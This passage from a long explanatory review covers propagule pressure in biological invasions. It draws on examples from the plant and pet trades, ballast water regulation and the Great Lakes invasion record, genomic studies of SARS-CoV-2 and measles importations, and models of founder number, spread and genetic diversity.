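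Economic use is still a valuable control when researchers study other influences on naturalization. European and North American plants are over-represented among the world's naturalized plants, and some biologists have suggested that they are naturally better invaders. Van Kleunen and colleagues found that these plants are also over-represented among economic plants. Among economic plants alone, those from Europe and North America were under-represented in the naturalized floras of most other continents, while those from temperate Asia remained over-represented almost everywhere. European plants may therefore owe much of their success to people carrying them abroad.

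### Animals sold as pets

The pet trade is an important source of introductions in some places. According to *Turning Negatives into Positives for Pet Trading and Keeping*, at least 140 alien species of reptile and amphibian had been introduced into Florida by 2010, almost 85% of them through the pet trade. These figures show how the animals arrived, but biologists need to compare species traded in different numbers to learn whether more popular pets establish more often.

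*Exotic Pet Trade as a Cause of Biological Invasions* reports a related comparison for vertebrates, in which Gippet and Bertelsmeier found that invasive species are over-represented in trade by an average factor of 7.4. If people traded 10% of all vertebrate species, for example, they would trade about 74% of the invasive ones.

Trade could cause invasions by supplying founders, but sales may also predict establishment partly because they indicate how fast a species breeds. *Human activities favour prolific life histories in both traded and introduced vertebrates* (2023) reports that mammals, reptiles and amphibians that breed fast and have long reproductive lives are more likely to enter the international live trade, and more likely to be introduced abroad. Earlier work by the same researchers found that highly fecund species are also more likely to establish and spread. Dealers can breed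 such animals cheaply and sell many of them, and those that escape can multiply quickly.

Establishment may also increase trade, because a species that is abundant in the wild in several countries is easy to catch and cheap to sell. The two most traded groups of reptiles and amphibians in the United States, slider turtles and American bullfrogs, are both among the world's worst invaders, so dealers can collect them from many wild populations.

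A species can be popular as a pet without becoming established in the wild. *Herping the African Continent* (2026), a review of alien reptiles and amphibians south of the Sahara, names the corn snake as the most common alien snake in captivity in South Africa. Corn snakes turn up in the wild in some of the country's urban areas, but the species has not established. One exception does not overturn a general tendency, but it shows that a large captive population does not necessarily provide many suitable founders.

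Sales figures are also a poor guide to genetic diversity, which helped founders in some of the experiments. According to the review, almost all axolotls (Mexican salamanders) in the pet trade descend from six animals that reached Paris in 1864. Even thousands of released axolotls would therefore share a handful of ancestors and bring less genetic variety than their numbers suggest.

Sardain and colleagues found that, for shipping, changes in propagule pressure had more effect than changes in the environment, but they cite a forecast for aquarium fish in the United States with the opposite result. They suggest this is because popular aquarium fish come from the tropics, and a warming climate will make American waters more like their native waters. If so, past sales will be a poor guide to future invasions, because many earlier releases went into water that was too cold.

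### Separating founder number from what travels with it

Cassey and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis found no detectable difference between effects estimated from proxies and from direct counts. This is encouraging, but opposing errors could have cancelled out. Random error in a proxy usually makes the relationship with establishment look weaker, while survey effort, disturbed habitat and hardiness can make it look stronger. A particular proxy may therefore be unreliable even if the average across proxies is roughly correct.

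Researchers can check a proxy by counting organisms in a sample of ships, crates or shops and comparing the counts with the traffic or sales figures. This tests the early steps of an introduction but doesn't measure how many of them later escape or survive.

Comparisons within one species remove many of the remaining problems, because the species' traits stay largely the same. *Drivers of alien species composition in bird markets across the world* points out that demand for pet birds may differ between countries. If a parrot sells by the thousand in one country and by the dozen in another with a similar climate, its breeding rate cannot explain why it establishes only in the first. Buyers' preferences could still be related to climate or wealth, so researchers would need to compare many pairs of countries.

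A sudden change in trade could provide a stronger test. A government might, for example, ban imports of ten finch species after a disease outbreak but still allow imports of ten similar species. If the banned finches establish fewer new populations over the following decades while the others keep establishing at the same rate as before, survey effort and habitat are unlikely explanations, because both groups live in the same country and the same birdwatchers look for them. Captive birds already in the country could keep escaping for years, so an early comparison might miss the effect.

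Accurate forecasts cannot replace such tests. In the nursery example, length of sale would correctly predict which shrubs naturalize in another region with the same climate, as long as nurseries there also dropped the shrubs that died. But if a government cut the sales period of every hardy shrub from 20 years to ten, it would prevent none of the naturalizations, because shrubs sold in the first two years would already have founded the wild populations.

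## Ballast water limits as a test of the relationship

Rules on ships' ballast water reduce the number of organisms that arrive, while most ships keep sailing the same routes. This makes the rules a more direct test of whether the number of arrivals affects establishment than a comparison of busy and quiet ports.

A ship with little cargo can be unstable, so its crew pumps water into tanks in the hull. The crew discharges this ballast water when the ship loads cargo, often on another continent. Harbour water contains plankton, the larvae of mussels and crabs, and sometimes fish. The biologist Anthony Ricciardi describes how the zebra mussel reached North America this way in *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, published in The Conversation. In the mid-1980s a ship from eastern Europe took on water containing mussel larvae, crossed the Atlantic and discharged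 some of it at a port on the Great Lakes.

### Exchange, flushing and treatment

In a ballast water exchange, the crew replaces harbour water with water from the open ocean, whose organisms rarely survive near a coast. The D-1 standard of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires crews to exchange at least 95% of the water by volume, according to IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention*. If larvae are evenly mixed through a tank, a 95% exchange leaves 5,000 out of 100,000.

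Exchange works best for ships travelling between freshwater ports, because salt kills many of the organisms left in the tank, though some survive (Ricciardi 2006, *Patterns of invasion in the Laurentian Great Lakes*). Between saltwater ports, a poor exchange can leave more organisms alive than no exchange. Wonham, Lewis and MacIsaac (2005), in *Minimizing invasion risk by reducing propagule pressure*, modelled species that survive at least as well after an exchange as before it. For these species, exchange lowers the risk only if the crew replaces enough water at the right time. For example, if 10% of larvae would survive the voyage in stale harbour water but 50% would survive in newly loaded ocean water, replacing 95% of the water leaves 2.5% of the original larvae alive. Replacing only 70% leaves 15% alive, compared with 10% if the crew had not exchanged any water.

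Crews use saltwater flushing for nearly empty tanks. Pumps leave some water and mud behind, so the crew rinses the tanks with seawater until the remaining water is as salty as the ocean. Onboard treatment instead removes or kills organisms with equipment such as filters, ultraviolet lamps or chlorine.

### What the D-2 standard allows

IMO's D-2 standard limits how many viable organisms each unit of discharged water may contain. In IMO's limits below, a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre and a colony-forming unit is roughly one living bacterium.

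| Organisms | Limit |
|---|---|
| At least 50 micrometres in their smallest dimension | Fewer than 10 per cubic metre |
| Between 10 and 50 micrometres | Fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| Toxin-producing cholera bacteria | Less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres |
| *Escherichia coli* | Less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
| Intestinal enterococci | Less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

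IMO adopted the underlying convention in 2004, and it came into force on 8 September 2017, according to DNV's *Ballast water management*. Under the D-2 standard's phase-in schedule, described in the law firm Thommessen's *Ballast Water Management Convention 2004*, new ships needed a treatment system on delivery, while older ships needed one by their first renewal survey for oil pollution prevention after 8 September 2019. Since 8 September 2024, the D-2 standard has applied to all ships under the convention.

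According to the Port of Rotterdam, the convention does not cover ships that take on and discharge water at the same location, or ships that make no international voyages. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ballast water* describes another way to exempt ships, in which countries assess the risk for a whole sea area instead of for each shipping route.

A ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres of water under the D-2 standard may release just under 100,000 organisms of the largest size class (10 × 10,000). The limit for the next size class is equivalent to 10 million organisms per cubic metre, so the same discharge may contain almost 100 billion of those. The standard does not cap the total, so a ship that discharges ten times as much water may release ten times as many organisms. It also allows all the organisms in a size class to belong to one species.

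The National Academies point out that the standard limits the density of organisms in the discharged water, but the chance of establishment depends on how many organisms a ship releases and how thinly they spread. If 100,000 animals mixed evenly through a harbour one square kilometre in area and ten metres deep, there would be one per 100 cubic metres. Many species would struggle to find mates at that density. However, Ricciardi and MacIsaac note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Ballast Water Exchange Policy in the Great Lakes* (2008) that some invaders reproduce asexually and others gather in swarms, so low density may not stop them. They saw no biological basis for the limit of ten per cubic metre beyond the idea that "lower is better".

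### Whether ships meet the limits

Many ships with treatment systems seem to exceed the limit for the largest organisms. The trade publication Marine Link reports a study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the limits for indicator microbes and for organisms smaller than 50 micrometres, but almost half of the samples exceeded the limit for larger ones. Performance did not improve over time. These figures do not show how much the failures added to propagule pressure, because samples with 11 and 11,000 organisms per cubic metre both count as failures.

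Small samples make the limit hard to enforce. If water contains exactly ten organisms per cubic metre, a 100-litre sample contains one on average and none about 37% of the time. Even at three times the limit, about 5% of such samples would contain none. Inspectors therefore have to filter large volumes to tell a ship that narrowly complies from one that doesn't.

Some harbours also make treatment difficult. According to Maritime Professional's *Vessel Ballast Water Management* (2024), IMO has approved interim guidance for ships that take on sediment-heavy water. According to the same article, it was never realistic to expect treated water to contain no viable organisms.

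### Why nobody could calculate a safe limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the US Coast Guard asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, for advice on setting ballast water limits. The National Academies' *Assessing the Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Invasion Risk in Ballast Water* summarises the study that the council's committee published in 2011. The committee found strong support for a link between the number of organisms released and the risk of invasion, but could not work out how much risk a particular limit would allow.

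It reviewed descriptive models, which fit a curve to past introductions, and mechanistic models, which calculate the risk by modelling processes such as birth, death and finding a mate. Mechanistic models should extrapolate better to untested conditions, but they need more information. For example, Kramer and Drake (2010) measured how the water flea *Daphnia magna* fared with and without predatory midge larvae. In their simulations, predators changed the dose-response curve from one that rises fastest at the start to one that is S-shaped. A model without predators would have overstated the risk from small releases.

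Models of either type can cover one species or many. Single-species models are easier to test, but a ballast tank can hold many species. A mechanistic model of ballast water discharge would need the number of individuals of every species released and a record of which species established. Nobody had collected these data. Records of invasions covered a century or more, whereas surveys of ballast water covered a small number of ships over a few months or years. Biologists had also sampled with nets of different mesh sizes and often could not identify the organisms to species.

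Researchers had tried to fill the gap with shipping data, but the results conflicted. In the Great Lakes, shipping tonnage explained about half of the variation in invasions between decades. But when Grigorovich and colleagues (2003) counted invasions in five-year intervals, their data showed no clear relationship with tonnage. Estimates of the risk per ship also differed. Drake and Lodge (2004) put it at 0.44 invasions per 1,000 ships, while Costello, Drake and Lodge (2007) put it at 0.14, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 5.2. The two estimates covered different invaders, since only the second was limited to animals that ships had brought. Across 17 US coastal ports, neither the number of ships carrying foreign ballast nor the volume they discharged was strongly related to the number of invaders.

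Reusser (2010) combined the volumes discharged at those 17 ports with densities of organisms measured in ballast tanks. The National Academies give the resulting rates as 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ invasions per organism released. At those rates, 1,000 discharges of 100,000 organisms each would cause between 0.001 and 1 invasion. The study's verbal description of the range implies rates about ten times higher. A regulator could not tell from these rates whether the D-2 standard would allow an invasion every year or one every thousand years.

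The committee nevertheless called a benchmark such as the D-2 standard a logical first step, because it would reduce the density of organisms below existing levels. It recommended that regulators then improve the limit using models and new data. In the short term, they could model a species with traits that help it invade, such as fast growth and asexual reproduction. A limit that stopped this species should also stop species less able to invade.

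Such a limit could be extremely strict. In the enclosure-based estimates, a single spiny water flea introduced by mid-August had a 14% chance of establishing a population. Keeping the average below one water flea per 10,000 cubic metres would require a limit 100,000 times lower than the D-2 limit for the largest organisms. Water fleas would probably do worse in a real harbour than in the enclosures. The committee considered extrapolating from small experiments to a discharge limit the greatest difficulty with the approach.

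To gather better data, it proposed experiments that could produce results in three to five years. It also suggested monitoring several places, such as San Francisco Bay, Chesapeake Bay and Tampa Bay, for at least ten years. Researchers would repeatedly measure the density of organisms in ballast water and the rate of invasion at each place, which would avoid the mismatch found in the existing records.

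*Modeling the relationship between propagule pressure and invasion risk* (2013), by committee member Marjorie Wonham and colleagues, considers how to set limits using models of single populations and of whole vectors (means of transport such as ballast water). For whole vectors, both propagule pressure and colonization pressure matter, so a count of all organisms is not enough. In a hypothetical case, one ship releases 100,000 animals of one species, and another releases 1,000 animals from each of 100 species. If each animal independently has a one in 100,000 chance of founding a population, both ships have a 63% chance of causing at least one invasion. But if every species needs at least 5,000 founders to have a realistic chance, only the first ship poses much risk.

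### Fewer invasions in the Great Lakes

The Great Lakes provide the best-known evidence that controlling ballast water can reduce invasions. Between 1959, when the modern St Lawrence Seaway opened to larger ocean-going ships, and 2006, biologists found a new established species every six to seven months on average. In *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (2022), Ricciardi and MacIsaac attribute 65% of the invasions since 1959 to ballast water.

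In 1993 the United States began requiring ships that entered the Great Lakes with ballast water to exchange it, but until 2006 the rule covered only about 10% of ships. Most of the others arrived full of cargo and declared no ballast, although their tanks held an average of about 46 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment. When such a ship unloaded, its crew pumped lake water into these tanks, then discharged the mixture at another port in the lakes to make room for new cargo. If every ship had posed the same risk, a perfect exchange on 10% of them would have reduced the expected number of invasions only from 19 to about 17.

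Canada made flushing mandatory for all transoceanic ships in 2006, and the United States followed in 2008. Inspectors tested whether the water left in the tanks had a salinity of at least 30 parts per thousand, close to that of the ocean. In The Conversation, Ricciardi gives the number of newly detected species before and after these rules.

| Period | Ballast rules | New species found | Average per year |
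|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | Largely unregulated | 19 | 1.5 |
| 1994–2006 | Exchange for ships that declared ballast | 26 | 2.0 |
| 2007–2019 | Strict regulation, including flushing | 4 | 0.3 |

The count fell by 85% between the second and third periods, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the rate had stayed the same, each of the 30 species found from 1994 to 2019 would have been equally likely to appear in either half of that time, and the chance of four or fewer appearing in the second half would have been about three in 100,000.

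Later counts remain low, with four new species established between 2014 and 2023, according to *Canadian Geographic*. The *State of the Great Lakes 2025 Report* (2026) rates the prevention of new invasions as good but the impact of invasive species as poor, because earlier invaders are still present and spreading.

### Other explanations for the decline

A species can live in the lakes for years before anyone finds it, which made the 1993 rule hard to judge. Costello, Drake and Lodge argued that exchange might have been completely effective, because every species found after 1993 could have arrived before then. In their 2008 letter, Ricciardi and MacIsaac replied that two of these species were too conspicuous to have gone unnoticed for so long. The water flea *Cercopagis pengoi*, found in 1998, clogs fishing lines, and the shrimp-like *Hemimysis anomala*, found in 2006, forms dense swarms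 near the shore. Drake, Lodge and Costello agreed that exchange had probably not been completely effective, but maintained that the data could not show how effective it was.

Delays in discovery are a weaker explanation for the drop after 2006. If two species had established each year until then, and biologists had found a tenth of the undiscovered species each year, about 20 species would have been undiscovered in 2006. Even if no more had established, biologists would have found about 15 of those 20 by 2019, but they found only four new species in total. Delays alone would therefore have made the drop more gradual. They could have caused it only if biologists had searched less or new species had become harder to find.

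Ricciardi reports that he and MacIsaac accounted for changes in search effort, ship traffic and water temperature, and that none explained any of the decline. Records from elsewhere are also evidence against a general fall in shipping or searching. Bailey and colleagues found that detections of alien aquatic species worldwide peaked at about 66 a year between 2005 and 2010 and then declined only slightly.

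Another possibility is that most of the European species able to invade the lakes had already done so. Costello, Drake and Lodge found no evidence of this effect in earlier data. Ricciardi and MacIsaac added that species from elsewhere keep spreading to European ports, which replenishes the supply of potential invaders. But both arguments predate most of the decline, so a later shortage remains possible.

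Ballast rules may not explain the whole decline. If ballast water had brought 65% of the 26 species found from 1994 to 2006, stopping it completely would have left about nine invasions in the next 13 years, rather than the four observed. With nine expected, four or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Ballast water might also have brought more than 65% of the species in the earlier period, or other measures, such as public education and bans on selling certain species, might have helped. Ricciardi (2023) accepts that other measures probably contributed but still considers ballast regulation the overwhelming cause. According to Michigan State University's *A recent history of Great Lakes nonindigenous species*, the three newest arrivals at the time, all small zooplankton, probably did not come in ballast water, as one would expect if the rules had largely closed this route.

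The decline is therefore good evidence that reducing arrivals can prevent invasions, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of founders. Flushing reduced the number of both organisms and species in the tanks. If it had removed 85% of the species and left the others as numerous as before, invasions could have fallen by about 85% even if the number of founders did not matter.

The decline also does not test the D-2 limits, which count freshwater and marine organisms equally. Salt water is especially harmful to freshwater organisms, the ones most likely to establish in the lakes, and any marine organisms that replace them cannot reproduce in fresh water. A saltwater port could receive the same number of organisms per cubic metre as a Great Lakes port and face a much higher risk, because more of the organisms could survive.

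## Repeated importations in human epidemics

Viruses mutate as they spread, and the mutations show which infections share a recent ancestor. Researchers can therefore use virus genomes to estimate how many separate introductions a country received and how many of them grew. Most invasion records lack this information. For example, nobody can tell which organisms in a ship's ballast water founded a population.

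### Infected travellers as founders

In an epidemic, an infected traveller is like a founder of an introduced species, and a lasting chain of local infections is like an established population. In *Emerging infectious diseases and biological invasions*, Ogden, Wilson and colleagues (2019) compare propagule pressure to the frequency and dose of infection. A virus can die out after a small introduction because an infected person meets too few people who can catch the disease. But a virus doesn't need to find a mate, so it avoids one of the main causes of Allee effects.

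Epidemiologists describe an epidemic's growth with the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each case infects. A chain of infection can keep growing only if *R* is above 1, just as a population can grow only if births exceed deaths.

The parallel weakens as an epidemic grows, because people who recover are usually immune for a time. If each case infects three people when everyone is susceptible, it infects only one on average once two-thirds of the population is immune. New importations then eventually die out, however many arrive. An outbreak can therefore end after infecting millions, whereas most failed introductions of animals end while the population is still small. Chains of infection also compete for susceptible people, since someone infected through one chain is no longer available to another.

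Epidemics also differ from species invasions in how people control them. Managers try to remove invasive species, but governments can respond to an epidemic within weeks, using quarantine, vaccines or lockdowns. A national lockdown affects every chain of transmission in the country at once, much as a bad winter affects every population of an introduced insect.

### Uneven transmission

Some infected people infect dozens of others, while many infect nobody. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, added this variation to a branching process, a type of model also used to describe small founding populations. In their model, people differ in how many others they tend to infect, and chance determines how many they actually infect. The number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution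 with mean *R* and dispersion *k*, where a smaller *k* means more uneven transmission.

When *R* is above 1, the probability *q* that a single importation dies out is the solution below 1 of

*q* = [1 + *R*(1 − *q*)/*k*]⁻ᵏ

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.16 for SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused an epidemic in 2003. If *R* is 3, 62% of cases infect nobody, and the rest infect an average of about eight people each. A single importation dies out about 76% of the time, but at least one of ten independent importations becomes established about 93% of the time. The table shows results for other values of *k*, with *R* at 3.

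| Dispersion *k* | Cases that infect nobody | One importation establishes | At least one of ten establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 16% | 83% |
| 0.16 | 62% | 24% | 93% |
| 0.27 | 51% | 35% | 99% |
| 0.87 | 27% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| No difference between people | 5% | 94% | over 99.9% |

When the average case infects three people, the chance that one importation establishes ranges from 16% to 94%, depending on how unevenly people transmit the infection. Repeated importations matter most when transmission is uneven, because if everyone transmits equally, the first importation will probably start an epidemic.

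Estimates of *k* vary widely. In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission*, Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) put it at about 0.1 for SARS-CoV-2, using early counts of imported and local cases in different countries. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review, gives 0.27, based on 9,591 cases, 67% of which infected nobody. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* compares 16 outbreak datasets, with values from 0.03 for MERS, another coronavirus disease, to 0.85 for one SARS-CoV-2 outbreak.

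Investigators may miss some infections, so a person with no recorded onward cases may still have infected someone. When *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* left out people at the ends of recorded chains, its estimates of *k* rose about tenfold, to a median of 0.87 for SARS. These estimates are probably too high, because they also leave out people who really infected nobody, but the 76% chance of extinction is clearly uncertain.

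Uneven transmission also affects which control measures work best. Suppose *R* is 3, *k* is 0.16 and a government wants to halve transmission. If everyone infects half as many people, *R* falls to 1.5 and one importation has a 10% chance of establishing. If the government instead isolates a random half of all cases before they infect anyone, *R* also falls to 1.5, but the chance of establishment is 5%.

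### Counting introductions from virus genomes

Researchers count introductions by arranging virus genomes from many countries into a family tree. A group of British genomes that branches off from viruses circulating abroad probably descends from one importation. Mutations accumulate at a roughly steady rate, so the differences within the group also indicate when its most recent common ancestor lived.

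That ancestor usually dates from after the traveller arrived, because the tree shows only the earliest transmission detectable from the sampled genomes. du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021), in *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK*, estimated this delay with travel data. For each day, they combined the number of travellers arriving from each country with the estimated number of infectious people there. The resulting curve of importations was similar in shape to the curve of common ancestors but about eight days earlier on average. They used this difference to estimate when each lineage had arrived. They could also estimate the share of lineages from each country, but not the origin of any particular lineage.

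Sparse sampling can make separate introductions look like one. Suppose two tourists catch nearly identical viruses at the same ski resort and each starts a chain of infection in Britain. Genomes from the resort might show that the two chains separated before the tourists travelled. Without those genomes, the chains look like one British lineage. Even thorough sampling cannot distinguish them if the viruses are identical. *Introduction and Rapid Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* describes a cluster of 236 identical genomes in Finland, 11 of which came from known importations, probably from several countries. Merging separate introductions makes estimates of their number too low and estimates of the largest lineages' sizes too high.

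Sparse sampling also hides small transmission chains. Du Plessis and colleagues had genomes for about 0.66% of estimated British infections up to 5 May 2020. They needed at least two genomes to identify a lineage, and random sampling at that rate would have had only a 14% chance of getting them from a chain of 100 infections.

### Many introductions and a few large lineages

*Genomic epidemiology reveals transmission patterns and dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (Geoghegan, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examined New Zealand's first wave. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) studied the arrival in England of a variant discovered in southern Africa in November 2021.

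| | United Kingdom, early 2020 | New Zealand, early 2020 | England, Omicron BA.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local genomes analysed | 26,181 | 649 | 48,748 |
| Share of confirmed cases | 9% | 56% | About 1% |
| Introductions found | 1,179 lineages and 1,650 single genomes | 277 | At least 6,455 |
| Share with signs of local spread | 42% included two or more genomes | 43% infected at least one other person; 19% infected more than one | 30% included two or more genomes |
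| Largest lineages | Eight held over 25% of genomes; the top two had more than 1,500 each | The largest grew after a wedding | Eight held over 60% of genomes, with more than 700 each |

The British share is 42% if each single genome is counted as a separate introduction. None of these shares is the probability of establishment, because a chain can infect several people and still die out. The shares are also hard to compare, since a chain of ten infections would probably appear in New Zealand's data but not in Britain's.

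In New Zealand, none of the 277 introductions led to lasting transmission. The country recorded no new cases for 25 days from 23 May 2020, and all the later cases that Geoghegan and colleagues report were in managed quarantine. If *R* had stayed at 3 and *k* at 0.16, the chance of 277 independent introductions all dying out would have been practically zero. But in the largest cluster, *R* fell from about 7 to 0.2 by the end of March, around the time of a strict national lockdown. With *R* below 1, more importations would have caused more infections but could not have established the virus.

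Of the 1,179 British lineages, 72% had fewer than ten genomes. The eight largest had all appeared before the government announced a lockdown on 23 March. By 1 June, more than 73% of lineages had gone undetected for over four weeks, and small ones tended to disappear first. Theory predicts that small populations are more likely to die out early, although sampling is also more likely to miss a small lineage that survives. *Large-scale sequencing of SARS-CoV-2 genomes from one region allows detailed epidemiology* reports that the number of lineages circulating in one English region fell from 20 in late April to one in July and August.

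An early arrival gave a lineage a large advantage. If cases double every three days, a lineage that starts 15 days before another will be 32 times as large. Tsui and colleagues found that about 6% of Omicron introductions, all from before 15 December 2021, caused about 80% of the infections reported in England by the end of January. Their simple model could reproduce the link between arrival date and lineage size even when every lineage transmitted equally well, so a large lineage is not necessarily more transmissible. However, merging separate lineages may have made some look older and larger than they were, which would exaggerate the advantage of arriving early.

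### Measles in North America

Measles is a recent example of importations that usually failed until one chain of transmission persisted. The United States eliminated the disease in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread there continuously for 12 months or more, but travellers kept bringing it back. According to CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns*, many later cases came from short outbreaks linked to unvaccinated young children who had recently been abroad.

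The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) reports that the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia on 17 November 2026 because the same lineage had circulated in each country for at least 12 months. This test resembles a biologist's definition of establishment in that it requires a persistent chain of transmission; even a hundred short outbreaks from separate importations would not meet it. The test could wrongly indicate persistence if a lineage died out in one country and soon returned from a neighbour, because the two chains would look like one.

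The United States had confirmed 5,412 measles cases in 2026 by 12 November. Only 18 were in international visitors, but this is not a count of importations because it excludes residents who caught measles abroad. Canada had lost its measles elimination status a year earlier. CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* reports that an outbreak starting with international travel in October 2024 accounted for all but 157 of the more than 5,000 cases recorded there in 2025. About 90% of the cases were in unvaccinated people.

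Small changes in vaccination coverage can determine whether an imported measles case leads to a growing outbreak. Coverage among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026. Two doses are 97% effective, according to *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025). If everyone not protected by vaccination were susceptible, the susceptible share would have risen from 7.7% to 10.4%. If one case would infect 12 people in a population without immunity, *R*, the average number of people each case infects, would have risen from 0.92 to 1.24. Importations that would once have died out could then start a lasting chain of transmission.

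Some communities have much lower vaccination coverage than the national average, and *R* may have been above 1 there all along. PAHO also warned in 2025 that cases were increasing worldwide, which probably meant more importations. The measles figures therefore cannot show how much of the resurgence came from lower immunity and how much from additional arrivals.

### The effects of border measures

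Travel restrictions can greatly reduce importations without preventing an epidemic. Arrivals in the United Kingdom fell by about 95% during March 2020, from roughly 1.75 million a week. Du Plessis and colleagues estimated that importations also fell, but they based this partly on the number of arrivals. The virus genomes, which are more independent evidence, also show few new lineages after March, although the lockdown could have stopped later importations from growing into detectable lineages. *Phylodynamics reveals the role of human travel and contact tracing* reports a similar slowdown in introductions to New Zealand, Australia, Iceland and Taiwan after international travel fell in mid-March.

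Cutting 1,000 infected arrivals by 95% still leaves 50. With *R* at 3 and *k* at 0.16, at least one of those 50 is almost certain to start a lasting chain of transmission. To keep the chance of such a chain below 50%, a government would have to stop all but two of the 1,000.

Fewer importations can still delay an epidemic. If cases double every three days, cutting importations by 90% from the beginning delays the epidemic by about ten days, which could give more people time to get vaccinated. The benefit is smaller if restrictions come late. Before England restricted travel from southern Africa on 26 November 2021, 29 of the Omicron lineages that Tsui and colleagues identified had arrived, including six of the eight largest. Importations kept rising after the restrictions, partly because outbreaks had begun in other countries with many flights to England. These results show the limits of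 the policy, but Tsui and colleagues did not set out to measure how many infections it prevented.

Quarantine lets infected people enter the country but reduces their chance of infecting anyone. *Understanding spatiotemporal symptom onset risk* reports 225 cases of Omicron BA.1 in Hong Kong in December 2021 and January 2022, of which 191 were importations that did not spread into the community. The other 34 belonged to two local chains, of eight and 26 cases, which both began with aircrew who were exempt from quarantine.

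## Whether founder number predicts spread and impact

A large founding group gives an introduced population a head start, but it may not last. Suppose two beetle populations double every year, one starting with 10 founders and the other with 100. The smaller population stays about 3.3 years behind while both are growing. Once each has filled a habitat that holds 100,000 beetles, the two populations are the same size.

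The speed of spread may not depend on the number of founders at all. In the standard model, which combines population growth with random movement, the edge of a species' range eventually advances at a constant speed of

2√(*rD*)

where *r* is the growth rate of a sparse population and *D* measures how far individuals move. If the edge advances by 4 km a year, a head start of 3.3 years is worth about 13 km. That is a third of the distance the population covers in a decade, but only about 3% of the distance it covers in a century.

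The head start from a larger founding population lasts much longer in species that multiply slowly. If a tree population grows by 2% a year, starting with ten times as many trees puts it about 116 years ahead, so founder number could still affect the size of its range long after it has established.

Barriers to movement can also prolong the effect. *Visibility from Roads Predict the Distribution of Invasive Fishes in Agricultural Ponds* notes that propagule pressure usually matters less to a species' distribution over time. But nearly 20 years after bluegill sunfish reached the study area, propagule pressure was still the main influence on which ponds contained them. The fish could rarely swim from one pond to another, so in effect each pond needed its own introduction.

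### Introductions that continue after establishment

Later releases can speed up spread by creating new starting points. If each population expands outwards at the same speed, ten well-separated populations occupy ten times the area of one until their ranges meet. A single population would take about 3.2 times as long to occupy that area. The brown anole, a Caribbean lizard, may have spread through Florida this way. According to WashU's *Biology study traces genes, shows lizard migration started in Florida* (2004), the lizard reached the Florida Keys in the late 1800s but began spreading on the mainland only in the 1940s, most likely from separate introductions.

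New arrivals can also rescue a declining population. Suppose a population in poor habitat loses 30% of its members each year, and 15 new animals then arrive. It settles at about 50 animals, counted just after each year's arrivals. With half as many arrivals it settles at about 25, and with none it dies out. In such cases, propagule pressure affects abundance and range as long as the releases continue.

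*Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure*, a field experiment on an invasive wetland plant, found that sowing more seeds partly made up for dry ground. The study suggests rescue as one reason, but sowing more seeds also makes it more likely that some land in a damp spot. The seeds' collection year affected long-term survival but not initial establishment.

### Genetic variation from several sources

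Releases from several places can mix versions of genes that were separate in the native range, which biologists call admixture. Suppose every lizard in one native population carries version A of a gene and every lizard in another carries version B, so neither population has any variation in that gene. If equal numbers from both interbreed in a new place, two randomly chosen copies of the gene will differ half the time.

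The biologist Jason Kolbe collected brown anoles throughout Florida in 2003 and compared their genes with those of anoles from Cuba and elsewhere. He and his colleagues found that the Florida lizards came from at least eight introductions and had substantially more genetic variation than native populations. Florida was the source of newer populations elsewhere in the world, some of which had kept this extra variation. *Admixture determines genetic diversity and population differentiation in the biological invasion* later confirmed that lizards from different sources had interbred, and that populations with more sources had more genetic variation.

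This is good evidence that repeated introductions increased genetic variation, but weaker evidence that the variation helped the anoles spread. The same introductions brought more lizards and gave them new places to spread from. Dlugosch and Parker (2008), in *Founding events in species invasions*, also point out that the large genetic gains probably took about a century to appear after the first introduction. The lizards were already spreading on the mainland by then, so the spread may have increased the variation by bringing populations together to interbreed.

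Factors other than the number of introductions also influence admixture. In the native range, genes from distantly related anoles can work poorly together in hybrids. Anole Annals' *An evolutionary portrait of the brown anoles invasion biology* (2021) reports that a change in natural selection can contribute to the increase in interbreeding among invasive anoles.

### How much variation founders lose

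A group of *N* founders usually carries 2*N* copies of each gene. Two copies drawn at random from the next generation descend from the same founder copy with probability 1/(2*N*), so the group keeps, on average, this share of the source population's heterozygosity (the chance that two random copies differ):

1 − 1/(2*N*)

A founding pair keeps on average 75% of the source population's genetic diversity, measured as heterozygosity, while ten founders keep 95% and a hundred keep 99.5%. Rare versions of genes are easier to lose. If a version makes up 1% of the copies in the source population, there is an 82% chance that none of ten founders carries it.

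Dlugosch and Parker compared introduced populations of 80 species with populations from their source regions. Excluding three species with unusually large gains, the introduced populations had lost an average of 18.7% of their heterozygosity. A population started by three founders would lose roughly this much in one generation, although a larger founding group could lose as much if it stayed small for several generations. The average number of versions of each gene had fallen by 15.5%.

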